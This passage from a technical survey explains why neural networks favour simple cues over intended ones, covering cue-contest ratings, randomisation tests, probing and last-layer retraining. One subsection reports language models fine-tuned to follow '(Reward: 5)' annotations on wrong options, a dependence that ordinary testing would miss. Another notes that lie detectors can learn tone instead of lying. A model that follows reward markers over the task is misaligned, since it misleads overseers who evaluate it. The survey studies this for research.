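and with more examples than that, the target wins.

The table keeps the 1,000-bit difference and assumes that the target is always right. The proxy makes its errors equally often for both answers.

| How often the proxy is right | Excess bits per example | Examples needed before the target wins |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | about 1,200 |
| 90% | 0.47 | about 2,100 |
| 99% | 0.081 | about 12,000 |
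| 99.44% | 0.050 | about 20,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 88,000 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

In the last row, both cues predict perfectly, so using the target saves no bits on the data, however large N becomes. The proxy model stays 1,000 bits shorter, so more data of the same kind never changes the choice. If the target is the simpler cue, the model uses it from the start, as the designers intend.

Marty and colleagues estimate the model bits for a cue by shuffling everything else in the data so that only that cue predicts the answer. They train fresh networks on larger and larger samples. After each run, they measure how much worse the network predicts the next batch of examples than the fully trained network does, and add up these differences. A cue that networks learn from a few examples therefore has a short description. The estimate doesn't require training on the ambiguous data, but it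 requires so many training runs that they used only small networks and simple images.

The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always indicated the correct answer, and its colour did so 75% of the time. The networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more, as the theory predicts.

In another experiment, more data made the networks less reliable. Because of noise in the labels, a network using only the digit's shape could reach at most 85% accuracy. Each image also had a column of pixels showing one of 100 random patterns, which indicated how colour related to the label in that image. A network that memorised the patterns could beat 85%, but it would fail on images with new patterns. The networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data and switched to the patterns when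 trained on more.

Across all the versions tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is strong evidence for the theory in small networks with cues that are easy to separate. The theory assumes that each candidate model uses a different set of cues, so it predicts a sudden switch from one model to another. The trained networks changed over gradually and probably used both cues for a while. The theory is therefore better at predicting which cue will dominate than whether the other will drop out.

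### Description length in language models

A language model has already learned a lot about text before it starts a new task, which makes some cues easier for it to use than others. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured the description length of cues in such models before fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). They then fine-tuned the models to recognise grammatical sentences.

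The researchers built 20 datasets, each pairing a grammatical rule with a proxy. In one, grammatical sentences had a verb that agreed with its subject and also began with certain words. The researchers then added conflict cases, in which only the proxy was present, and recorded the smallest share of these cases in the data at which the model learned the rule almost perfectly.

The easier the rule was to extract relative to the proxy, the fewer conflict cases the model needed to learn to use the rule. The rank correlation was −0.82 for the language model BERT and −0.50 for GPT-2 (−1 would mean a perfect inverse ranking). When the rule was the easier cue, models used it even if the two cues always coincided in training. Lovering and colleagues say they did not establish that ease of extraction causes a model to use a cue.

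Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt contained the target cue and negatively if it did not. When training included no conflict cases, models did better on them at test time if the target was relatively easy to extract. For three progressively harder targets, the share of conflict cases needed in training to stop the model from following the proxy alone was 1%, 5% and 50%. The results exclude runs in which fine-tuning failed.

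### One strength number for each cue

In an August 2026 study, researchers ran contests between cues and used the results to estimate the strength of each. They chose 37 features of text, each with two values, such as Spanish or English, code or no code, confident or hedged, and lying or truthful. For each pair of features, they trained a classifier to separate two combinations of values that differed in both features, so it could use either one. They then tested it on the other two combinations, where the features gave conflicting answers. For example, one classifier learned to separate Spanish code from English prose and was tested on Spanish prose and English code.

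They could build a full grid for 663 pairs. Each pair can also correlate the other way round (English code against Spanish prose), which makes 1,326 contests. They ran each contest on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in two ways. They fine-tuned the whole model to name the category, and separately they left the model unchanged and trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input.

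The result of a contest is the average logit in favour of one feature over the other on the conflict cases. The researchers then gave each feature a single strength so that the difference between two strengths matched the result as closely as possible, much as chess ratings predict results between players. If one feature has a strength of 10 and the other 4, the classifier should favour the first by 6, which is odds of about 400 to 1. (The result measures only the gap, so a classifier that uses one cue with weight 6 gets the same result as one that uses two cues with weights 8 and 2.)

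To test the ratings, they left out one pair at a time, recalculated the ratings from the rest and predicted the winner of the missing pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The rankings were also consistent. With fine-tuning, when one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first beat the third 98.4% of the time.

These predictions are good, but they require earlier contests involving both features, so you have to train classifiers on a new cue before you can rate it. For probes, you can instead estimate a feature's strength from how far it shifts the model's average activations, because the two are closely correlated.

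Simple algebra explains why. Suppose feature A shifts the activations by a vector a and feature B by a vector b. A probe trained where they agree points roughly along a + b. An example where they conflict lies along a − b, so the probe scores it

(a + b) · (a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖².

The feature with the larger shift wins. A shift twice as large counts four times as much, as it did in the one-layer model.

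This works less well for fine-tuning. Activation shifts averaged over the passage had a rank correlation of 0.63 with fine-tuning strength, compared with 0.85 for shifts measured just before the model answered. Cue strengths in probes also differed from those in fine-tuning, so a cue's success in a probe is only a rough guide to what the model will learn from fine-tuning.

The language of the text and "leetspeak" (writing 4 for a and 3 for e, for example) were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest between emotional tone and lying, the classifier was given a flatly written passage in which every sentence was false, and it grouped the passage by tone at odds of about 270 to 1. The ranking was broadly similar in a 27-billion-weight model, although harmfulness was relatively stronger. A lie detector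 trained on data where lies also differ in tone from true statements is therefore likely to detect tone instead.

Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made the fine-tuned model follow it more, including in most cases where the model had favoured the competing feature. For example, fine-tuning on Spanish code and English prose taught the model to follow language, but it learned to follow code when the instructions asked it to distinguish code from prose. In the larger model, naming the feature worked even for lying. However, the fine-tuned model followed some of the strongest features less when they were named. Naming a feature barely changed what probes followed, even though the model whose activations they read had seen the same instructions.

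A single strength number for each feature predicts the same winner whichever way two features correlate, but for some pairs the winner changed. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it learned mood. When they fine-tuned it to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones, it learned confidence. Reversing the correlation also changed the winner between sycophancy and hedging, and between sycophancy and the use of parentheses. The winner changed more often when the two features had related activations, but the researchers found no rule that predicted when it would. It almost never changed with probes.

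The method also worked poorly when two features had similar strengths. About 40% of fine-tuning runs on such pairs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every input and so used neither feature. The ratings were less reliable with six correlated features than with two.

AI systems wrote much of the study's code, and nobody reviewed it in detail. Language models also wrote and labelled most of the passages, which the researchers only spot-checked. The researcher who wrote up the study thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The general ranking deserves more confidence than the individual reversals because it also appeared in other language models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

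## Measuring which cue decides the output

A tester can check these predictions by changing the trained network's input and recording the effect on its output. One way is to randomise a cue by replacing it with the version from a randomly chosen example, so that it still looks normal but carries no information about the right answer. The tester can also remove a cue by deleting it or covering it up, or show the network conflict cases, in which the cues point to different answers.

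### Three networks that all follow A

Suppose a network's logit for "yes" is 7 when cues A and B both point to yes, and 3 when A points to yes and B to no. If each cue adds a fixed amount to the logit, then

A + B = 7 and A − B = 3,

so A contributes 5 and B contributes 2.

Like the earlier 3A + B network, this one gives A's answer whenever the two cues conflict, here with a probability of 95%. But B supplies two-sevenths of the logit on ordinary inputs, and it would decide the answer if A were so faint that it contributed less than 2.

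The table compares this network with two others that also follow A in every conflict. It gives each network's logit for an example whose right answer is yes. When one cue is randomised, it points to yes half the time, while the other cue still points to yes.

| Test | 5A + 2B | 7A | 7A, but 7B if A is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues point to yes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Randomise B | 7 or 3 | 7 | 7 |
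| Randomise A | 7 or −3 | 7 or −7 | 7 or −7 |
| Remove B | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Remove A | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| A points to yes, B to no | 3 | 7 | 7 |

All three networks have the same accuracy in every row except "Remove A", where the middle one performs at chance. The logits provide more information. If they stay the same when B is randomised, the output doesn't depend on B while A is present. If accuracy falls to chance when A is randomised, the network needs A, though it may use B as well. Conflict cases show which cue contributes more. Only removing A shows that the network in the last column can use B as a backup.

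### Forty-nine perfect cues that made no difference

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used randomisation to test how extreme simplicity bias can be. They built data in which all the cues predicted the label perfectly and differed only in simplicity. They measured a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a classifier needs to get every answer right from that cue alone.

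Each input was a list of 50 numbers. For a "linear" cue, one class has values from 0.1 to 1 and the other from −1 to −0.1, so one threshold separates them. For a "slab" cue, the classes occupy alternating bands of values. Separating them requires a boundary with four straight pieces for five bands and six for seven bands. One dataset had a linear cue and 49 five-band cues, and another had a five-band cue and 49 seven-band cues.

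They also made a dataset called MNIST-CIFAR, in which each picture has a handwritten digit from MNIST in one half and a small photograph from CIFAR in the other. The digit, which is the simple cue, is always a 0 when the photograph shows a car and a 1 when it shows a truck.

The researchers measured accuracy after randomising the simple cue, and again after randomising all the complex ones. They also measured the AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how well the logits rank the examples. It is 1 if every example of one class scores above every example of the other, and about 0.5 if the order is random and the classes are the same size. The AUC can reveal a minor cue that accuracy misses. In the 5A + 2B network, randomising A gives an accuracy of 50% but an AUC of about 0.8, because B still raises the scores of the "yes" examples.

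With the simple cue randomised, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.54 for every network tested on these datasets. With all the complex cues randomised, the AUC stayed at 1.00 and the logits hardly changed. By any of these measures, the networks used only the simple cue. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the lists of numbers, and for four standard image classifiers on the pictures.

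The networks were able to learn the complex cues. Without the linear cue, networks trained the same way on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy from the slabs, and one of the image classifiers could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time. With both kinds of cue present, the network used only the simple one in every variation Shah and colleagues tried. They tested three optimisers, four activation functions (the fixed function each neuron applies), weight decay, light dropout, and starting weights ten times smaller or larger. They also tested 249 complex cues against a single simple one.

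The exception was a network that had already learned to use slabs. When they trained it further on data that included a linear cue, it learned to use both cues.

They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and a simplified dataset of one linear cue, one three-band cue and many noise inputs. After one pass through the data, the weights on the linear cue are larger than those on the three-band cue by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, and the weights on the three-band cue have barely moved from their starting values.

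### When the simple cue was the worse one

Shah and colleagues then made the linear cue less reliable. In 10% of examples, its value fell in a middle range that gave no information about the class, so a classifier using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy. The other 49 cues, all seven-band slabs, still predicted the class perfectly.

The best networks from a search over 180 combinations of training settings scored about 95% on test data, and 50% when the linear cue was randomised. A network that used any one of the slabs properly would have scored 100%.

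The networks classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples correctly, more than the linear cue allows. They had therefore memorised many of the examples that the linear cue left undecided, much as the linear classifier in Puli and colleagues' simulation memorised noise.

Ensembling, a common remedy that combines the predictions of several separately trained networks, also failed when the data contained a linear cue that was right 75% of the time. Every network relied on that cue and made the same mistakes, so the test accuracy of ensembles of up to ten networks stayed at 75%. When all the cues were five-band slabs, separate networks relied on different ones, and ensembles of five and ten raised test accuracy from 75% by about 15 and 20 points.

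Adversarial training adjusts each training input slightly in whatever way most increases the loss, so that the network learns to withstand such changes. Shah and colleagues tried it on data with ten five-band cues and ten seven-band cues, where only a network that combined both kinds could withstand the larger changes. With small changes, the networks combined several of the simpler five-band cues and ignored the seven-band cues. With changes too large to withstand using five-band cues alone, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

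### How far the result extends

All of these data were built so that each cue occupied a separate part of the input or varied independently of the others within a class. In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit and the photograph also indicated the same class in every example, like the redundant cues in the two-path model, so once a network had learned the digit, it had almost no error left to reduce by learning the photograph.

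In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) changed the pairing so that the digit only partly determined the label. The label was the object in the photograph: car, cat, dog or truck. In training, the digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats, so a network had to use the photograph to choose between those two.

The test pictures paired digits and photographs freely. The network labeled 99.7% of the pictures with a 1 as a car or a cat, regardless of the object shown, and it labeled 99% of the dogs in these pictures as cats. Across all test pictures, it named the right object in only 49% but distinguished vehicles from animals in 97%. The digit determined which answers were possible and the photograph decided between them, so the network used both cues in a fixed order. The use of only one cue on the original pictures therefore doesn't mean that networks cannot learn to use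 a digit and a photograph together.

Ordinary data don't come with separate cues to randomise. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for a small set of directions in the input that fixes a network's output. They combined one example's components along those directions with the rest of another example. If the output matches that for the first example, the network isn't using the rest of the input. They then trained a new network on the unused part alone, and it reached high accuracy, so that part also contained usable cues.

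They found this pattern on ordinary photographs, including the waterbirds and landbirds. This is the best evidence here that near-exclusive use also occurs outside constructed data, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer. The directions may not match anything a person would call a cue, so the test doesn't show whether a network is using the bird or the background.

### Language models trained on correct answers

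Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, tested whether a language model comes to depend on an annotation that always marks the correct answer. They fine-tuned three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) on 8,000 multiple-choice common-sense questions. The correct option always carried the note "(Reward: 5)" and the others "(Reward: 0)". The target answer was always correct, so a model could produce it either by solving the question or by following the note.

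At test time, Jia and Wu moved the high reward to a wrong option. The models trained with notes chose that option on 97% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 16% for models fine-tuned on the same questions without notes. When Jia and Wu removed the notes, the models trained with them still answered 72% to 78% of questions correctly on average, so a developer who tested only without notes would have seen little wrong.

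Models trained with the nonsense word "Florp" instead of "reward" behaved the same way, so the word's meaning was not needed. Telling the models to ignore the notes also made almost no difference. Qwen3 still followed the misleading note on 97% of questions and Gemma on 100%. In another experiment, only about 61 of 6,000 training examples carried notes. Accuracy under misleading notes was then about 50% for Qwen3 and 48% for Gemma, compared with 67% and 82% in separate runs trained without notes.

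Jia and Wu also recorded the models' scores for each option, so we can test whether the cues' contributions are additive. The table gives the average score of the right option minus that of a chosen wrong one.

| Where the high reward is | Qwen3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| On the right option | 23.7 | 20.2 |
| No notes | 13.4 | 11.6 |
| On the wrong option | −22.9 | −18.6 |

If the question and the note each added a fixed amount, Qwen3's figures would give

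question + note = 23.7 and question − note = −22.9,

so the question would contribute 0.4 and the note 23.3. But with no notes the question contributes 13.4. The contributions clearly don't add. The question hardly matters while a note marks one option, and matters a great deal when there are no notes. This is close to backup use, and neither the conflict cases nor the accuracy without notes would have shown it alone.

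Making a cue uninformative can have a different effect from removing it. When Jia and Wu put the high reward on every option, Qwen3 and Llama still answered 80% and 74% of questions correctly, but Gemma's accuracy fell to 37%.

They also varied how often the note was right in training. On school mathematics questions, the models' tendency to follow the note rose most steeply when it was right roughly nine times in ten. As the note's reliability rose from 50% to 100%, accuracy without notes fell from 81–87% to 32–41%. On science questions, Qwen3 came to follow the note almost as completely but kept 86% accuracy without it. The mathematics and science experiments also differed in format and training settings, so the comparison doesn't show that the subject caused the difference.

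Part of the tendency to follow the misleading note may also predate training with notes. A Qwen3 model fine-tuned only on general instructions, without notes, followed the misleading note in 60% of its answers. Training on questions without notes may suppress this tendency, and training with notes may let it return.

### Fine-tuning compared with preference training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a given answer. Preference training uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Jia and Wu trained Qwen3 on the same questions with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. The DPO setting β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour.

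| Training | Questions on which the marked wrong letter scored highest |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99% |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 81% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 62% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | no usable result |

At the highest β, the letter A scored highest on every question with or without the note, so the measurement couldn't detect its effect. The other rows show that preference training can also make a model depend on a reliable cue. They don't show that preference training causes less dependence than supervised fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning run used a learning rate ten times as high.

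The figures are also based on the model's first-letter scores, not its finished answers. The preference-trained models began by writing out their reasoning, and the test cut them off before they reached an answer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* that the answer read from the first token (the first piece of text the model produces) disagreed with the generated answer on up to a fifth of prompts.

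### Conflict cases lie outside the training data

Statisticians have long criticised measuring a cue's importance by randomising it. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains that when two cues are strongly related, shuffling one creates combinations absent from the training data. The model then has to extrapolate, and the resulting scores can be highly misleading. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes restricting the shuffles so that the new inputs stay close to the original data.

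Restricting a shuffle to cue combinations seen in training helps when the cues sometimes disagree. If the target and proxy agree in every training example, the restricted shuffle changes nothing, so any test that separates them has to use unfamiliar inputs. The result still shows what the network does with those inputs, but it is weaker evidence about how much each cue contributes to the output on ordinary ones.

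Sometimes the network's output matches neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, examined the standard pictures in which shape and texture indicate different classes. When the scoring allowed all the usual labels, the output of convolutional image classifiers matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%, and about three-quarters of outputs matched neither. When the scoring allowed only a short list of labels, the figures were 20% for shape and 30% for texture.

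The usual score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues, shape or texture. Texture accounts for 84% of those answers on the first count and 60% on the second. As Kim and colleagues point out, a network that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% gets the same score as one that names them 80% and 20% of the time. Testers therefore need to report how often the network followed each cue and how often it followed neither.

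### A blank can be a cue

Researchers usually remove a cue from a picture by painting over it. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares of photographs and found that a standard image classifier often changed its answer to "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton". This happened even when they covered the least relevant squares first. The network was responding to the pattern of black squares, so the change in its answer gave little information about the parts of the picture they had covered.

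They found two remedies. Vision transformers process a picture as a set of patches, so a tester can leave some patches out instead of covering them, and the networks' answers then mostly stayed the same. Convolutional networks need a complete picture, but retraining them with half of each picture blacked out made them much less sensitive to blanks. However, the retrained network may not use the same cues as the original.

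The result of a test also depends on how much the tester removes. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, 2025) smoothed away the texture of photographs, and a standard network, ResNet-50, kept 80% of its accuracy. It kept only 28% when they cut the photographs into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. They concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape, although conflict tests had suggested that they depend on texture.

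But shuffling may simply destroy more of the information in a picture than smoothing does. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* therefore measures the damage separately. It takes simple image statistics and compares how far apart the categories are with how much pictures vary within each category. The damage is

1 − (separation after the change / separation before it).

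When blurring and warping damaged the picture equally, all five convolutional networks in the study lost more accuracy from blurring, which again suggests that they rely on texture. The study also replaced shuffling with warping, so equalising the damage may not explain the whole reversal.

### The two conflict cells can disagree

The calculation at the start of this section used only one kind of conflict, where A points to yes and B to no. Suppose the logit is 1 in the opposite conflict, where A points to no and B to yes, and −7 when both point to no. The network's output then matches A in the first conflict and B in the second. The output is yes whenever either cue points to yes, as in the red-or-circle rule.

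Writing each cue as +1 for yes and −1 for no, the four logits fit

1 + 4A + 3B − AB.

A contributes 4 on average and B contributes 3, not the 5 and 2 suggested by the first cell. The output also depends on a constant term that favours yes and a term for how the cues interact. Testing one conflict cell can't reveal either term.

Gupta and colleagues studied consistency training, which teaches a language model to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". One of their models answered D to 54% of questions that had no hint. This constant preference made the model seem to resist hints towards the other letters, when often it was only choosing D as usual.

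Tests that used only misleading hints also missed a side effect of the training. When the model would otherwise have been wrong, hints towards the right answer lost about as much influence as misleading ones. The models had learned to give hints less weight rather than to judge whether they were correct. How much less weight they gave a hint also depended on its position. For one method, Gupta and colleagues compared hints that the original model had followed about equally often. Training reduced how often the model followed the hint by 82% when the hint came before the answer options, as it had in training, but by only 17% when it came after them.

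## Checking whether the losing cue is still represented

When a network's output ignores a cue, its activations may still encode the cue, or may no longer do so after training. Conflict cases can't distinguish these possibilities because the network gives the same answers either way, but a simple classifier trained to predict the cue from the activations often can.

### Reading a cue from frozen activations

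Such a classifier is called a probe or decoder. To train one, you keep the network's weights fixed, record one layer's activations for a set of inputs, and train the decoder to predict a cue's value, such as the shape in each picture, from those activations alone. Most decoders are linear, so they score each possible value with a weighted sum of the activations.

A decoder's high score on new pictures is weak evidence without controls that the network represents a cue, because the decoder can learn a proxy too. It needs data in which the cues vary independently, even if the network was trained without such data. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports misleading scores of 100% from decoders applied to models that answer questions about diagrams. Decoders trained to give the colour of one particular node instead gave the colour of whatever node was in their patch of the image.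 Adding diagrams without that node, with "not applicable" as the right answer, removed the shortcut.

Another control is an untrained network of the same design, since random weights scramble the input without erasing it. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. A linear decoder applied to one layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image classifier, could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Only the difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores shows how training affected a cue.

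A decoder can also learn a task that the network never solved. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who gave words arbitrary labels and trained decoders to predict them. If a decoder predicts the arbitrary labels as accurately as the real property, much of its accuracy comes from its own training rather than from the network's representation. Conversely, a linear decoder can miss a cue that the network stores in a nonlinear form, so its failure doesn't show that the cue is absent, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

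### Why decodable does not mean used

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network small enough to check by hand. It adds three numbers, i, j and k, and its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k and k. The output equals the second unit, and the other two have an output weight of zero. A decoder can recover i + j and k perfectly from the first and third units, but changing either unit doesn't change the output.

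Language models also show a gap between what a decoder can read from their activations and what they use to answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's activations into features and ranks them twice, by how much weight the decoder gives them and by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer depends on them. The two rankings overlap only weakly. Removing features that rank high on both lists flips the answer much more often than removing the same number of features that only the decoder relies on.

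To show that a network uses a cue, you therefore have to change the activations and watch the output. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) separates decoding from use in robot-control models. It calls a signal weakly decodable if the decoder works on ordinary data, and strongly decodable if the decoder also works on inputs altered to break the usual correlations. A signal is steerable if shifting the activations along the decoder's direction changes what the robot does. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a cue can also affect the output from a layer where it is not yet easy to decode linearly, so a decoder's failure at one layer doesn't rule out use.

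### Perfect cues that training suppressed

Hermann and Lampinen's main experiment used pictures with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In each training set, two of the three cues predicted the label perfectly and the third varied freely. They trained two kinds of image classifier from random weights, then decoded all three cues using pictures in which the cues were unrelated to each other.

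One of the two perfect cues was always much more decodable than the other. In both kinds of network, colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more than texture. Untrained networks gave the same order. Decoding from an untrained network is therefore a quick way to guess which cue will win, although this experiment tested the guess on only two pairs of cues.

The losing cue sometimes ended up less decodable than before training. This happened to shape in two layers of AlexNet when colour was also available, even though shape predicted every label. Gradient starvation alone would not explain the fall, because a cue that receives no training signal should stay as decodable as it was at the start. Either the weight changes that helped the network use colour or the weight decay that the researchers applied throughout must have made shape less decodable. Hermann and Lampinen call such a cue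 suppressed, which is different from a cue that is only ignored, meaning that it is still decodable but does not influence the output.

An easy cue also suppressed a more predictive one in an experiment on strings of 32 binary digits. A single linear layer could read the easy cue from the first half of the string. The harder cue, in the second half, depended on whether two digits differed, which no linear layer can compute. The network still preferred the easy cue when it agreed with the answer 80% of the time and the harder cue agreed 90% of the time.

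Decoders could reliably recover the harder cue only from networks that used it, and nonlinear decoders did little better. Yet a decoder could recover a single digit from the second half about 80% of the time, even when the harder cue wasn't predictive. The network represented the parts of the cue but had not combined them. These networks were trained on only 256 examples, and according to Marty and colleagues' theory, a larger dataset could have made them favour the better cue.

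### Birds without their backgrounds

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that losing cues were much better represented. They used the Waterbirds dataset, in which the type of bird (waterbird or landbird) is the target and the background is the proxy. Their networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classifies least accurately.

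| Training pictures | Normal test pictures | Test pictures with the background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background unrelated | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Bird and background agree in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Bird and background always agree | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row never saw a conflict case. It gave the label that matched the background for most pictures in its worst group, but recognised the bird almost perfectly when there was no background. The network in the last row, which never saw any backgrounds in this training, also did badly on normal pictures, so some of the loss of accuracy in the other rows may come from distraction rather than from using the background as a cue.

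Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks to name the background, with the bird as the proxy. If the bird and background always agree in training, this is the same task as naming the bird, because every picture gets the same label. Worst-group accuracy for the background was 36.1%. When the bird and background conflict, an answer that is wrong for the background is right for the bird. So if the two training runs behaved alike, the network's answer matched the bird in about 38% of one kind of conflict case and about 64% of the other.

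A network trained on Waterbirds used both the bird and the background, so describing it as "a network that follows the background" would be misleading. Its logit for a whole picture was close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and the background alone, although the background often outweighed the bird.

### Paired pictures and a stricter control

Because the Waterbirds networks had already learned a lot from ImageNet, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random weights. They used paired images like those in which Shah and colleagues had shown networks using one cue exclusively. The top half of each image, the proxy, was a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, the target, was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset. The target always matched the label, and the top digit agreed with it in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images.

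At 100%, the networks scored 0% in their worst conflict group, but a decoder trained on balanced data still recovered the target with high accuracy in every dataset except cars and trucks. At 99% and 95%, it recovered the target in all three datasets, almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

At 100% correlation, a high decoding score doesn't always show that the network learned the bottom cue. As a control, the researchers trained networks on the top digits alone, then trained decoders for the bottom halves, which those networks had never seen. The decoders scored 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles. Training on both halves at 100% correlation gave about the same scores as the control for clothes and vehicles, and a clearly better score only for 7s and 9s, at 99%. Features learned for telling a 0 from a 1 apparently also help to tell a coat from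 a dress, so the high score for clothes is no evidence that the network learned anything about clothes. When the correlation was 99% or 95%, the decoders beat the control for all three targets.

In another experiment, colour was the proxy for which pair of digits a picture showed. When colour predicted the pair correctly 99.5% of the time, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, and a decoder raised it to 80.4%. When colour was always correct, the decoder raised it from 0% to 77.3%. A network trained without the correlation scored 94.5%. Some of the 77.3% may not be a result of training, because much can also be decoded from a network with random weights.

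### Retraining the last layer as a test

A linear decoder on the last hidden layer has the same form as the network's own output layer, so you can replace that layer with the decoder, a method called last-layer retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues discard the output layer, freeze everything else and train a new output layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of every combination of target and proxy. They repeat the training ten times on different balanced samples and average the weights.

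If the modified network handles conflict cases well, the information was already in the last hidden layer, but the old output weights kept it from determining the answer. For the table below, the researchers left conflict cases out of the first round of training and used them only to retrain the last layer.

| Target | Proxy | Worst-group accuracy before | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
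| Kind of bird | Background | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 8.4% | 66.5% |
| How two sentences relate | Negation words | 66.0% | 73.0% |

The gain depends on the balance of the second dataset. Earlier work had reported a "free lunch", in which retraining helped even with data as unbalanced as the original. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the proportion of conflict cases separately in the two datasets and found significant gains only when the second was better balanced. They traced the earlier successes mainly to steps that had improved the balance indirectly, such as giving more weight to examples the network got wrong.

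Reweighting learned features also has limits when the retraining data are well balanced. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on pictures whose texture was an unreliable cue to the class. On pictures whose shape and texture indicated different classes, its shape score rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on pictures with unreliable texture reached 81.4%.

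### What decides between suppressed and ignored

Hermann and Lampinen's results and Kirichenko and colleagues' are compatible, because their experiments differed in ways that affect whether a second cue survives.

The strength of the correlation is one. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated how much a learned proxy slows the learning of a target that is always right. Suppose the proxy is right in a share λ of the examples. A network that has made the best possible use of the proxy alone gives the proxy's answer a probability of λ. The probability it still gives to the wrong answer, q, is then 1 − λ on examples where the cues agree and λ on conflict cases. The average is

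λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ).

Before training, q is ½ everywhere, so learning the proxy multiplies the target's training signal by 4λ(1 − λ). The signal falls to 36% of its original strength when the proxy is right 90% of the time, 4% at 99% and zero at 100%. Training at 99% is slow, but the signal doesn't shrink further before the network starts to learn the target. In the experiments with a 99% proxy, the networks eventually learned the target perfectly.

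Those networks received fresh examples at every step, so they couldn't memorise the conflict cases. Networks trained on a fixed dataset might memorise them, as Puli and colleagues' linear classifier did, so a correlation just below 100% doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the losing cue.

It also matters which cue is imperfect. In the paired pictures at 99%, the digit sometimes indicated the wrong label, and only the target could explain those examples. Hermann and Lampinen instead paired a perfect cue with a second that matched it 10% to 90% of the time, so learning the second cue could not correct any errors. Its representation generally stayed at or below its untrained level, and rose slightly above it only at 90%.

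Qiu and colleagues used parities as cues and found that simpler proxies delayed learning of the target more, though even a proxy almost as complex as the target caused a delay. Separate groups of neurons learned the two cues. The proxy's neurons usually kept their role after the network had learned the target, and last-layer retraining worked mostly by reducing the weights on them. In the paired pictures, cars versus trucks was the hardest target and the only one that decoders recovered poorly at 100% correlation.

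Pretraining on other data explains much of the Waterbirds result. An ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy when Kirichenko and colleagues gave it a new last layer. Networks that started from random weights reached only 53.9% after the same treatment, little better than guessing. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested a larger pretrained network, which scored 94.0% before training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. They concluded that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of how well networks learn features. The Waterbirds result mostly shows that fine-tuning on a perfect proxy need not destroy a cue the network already had.

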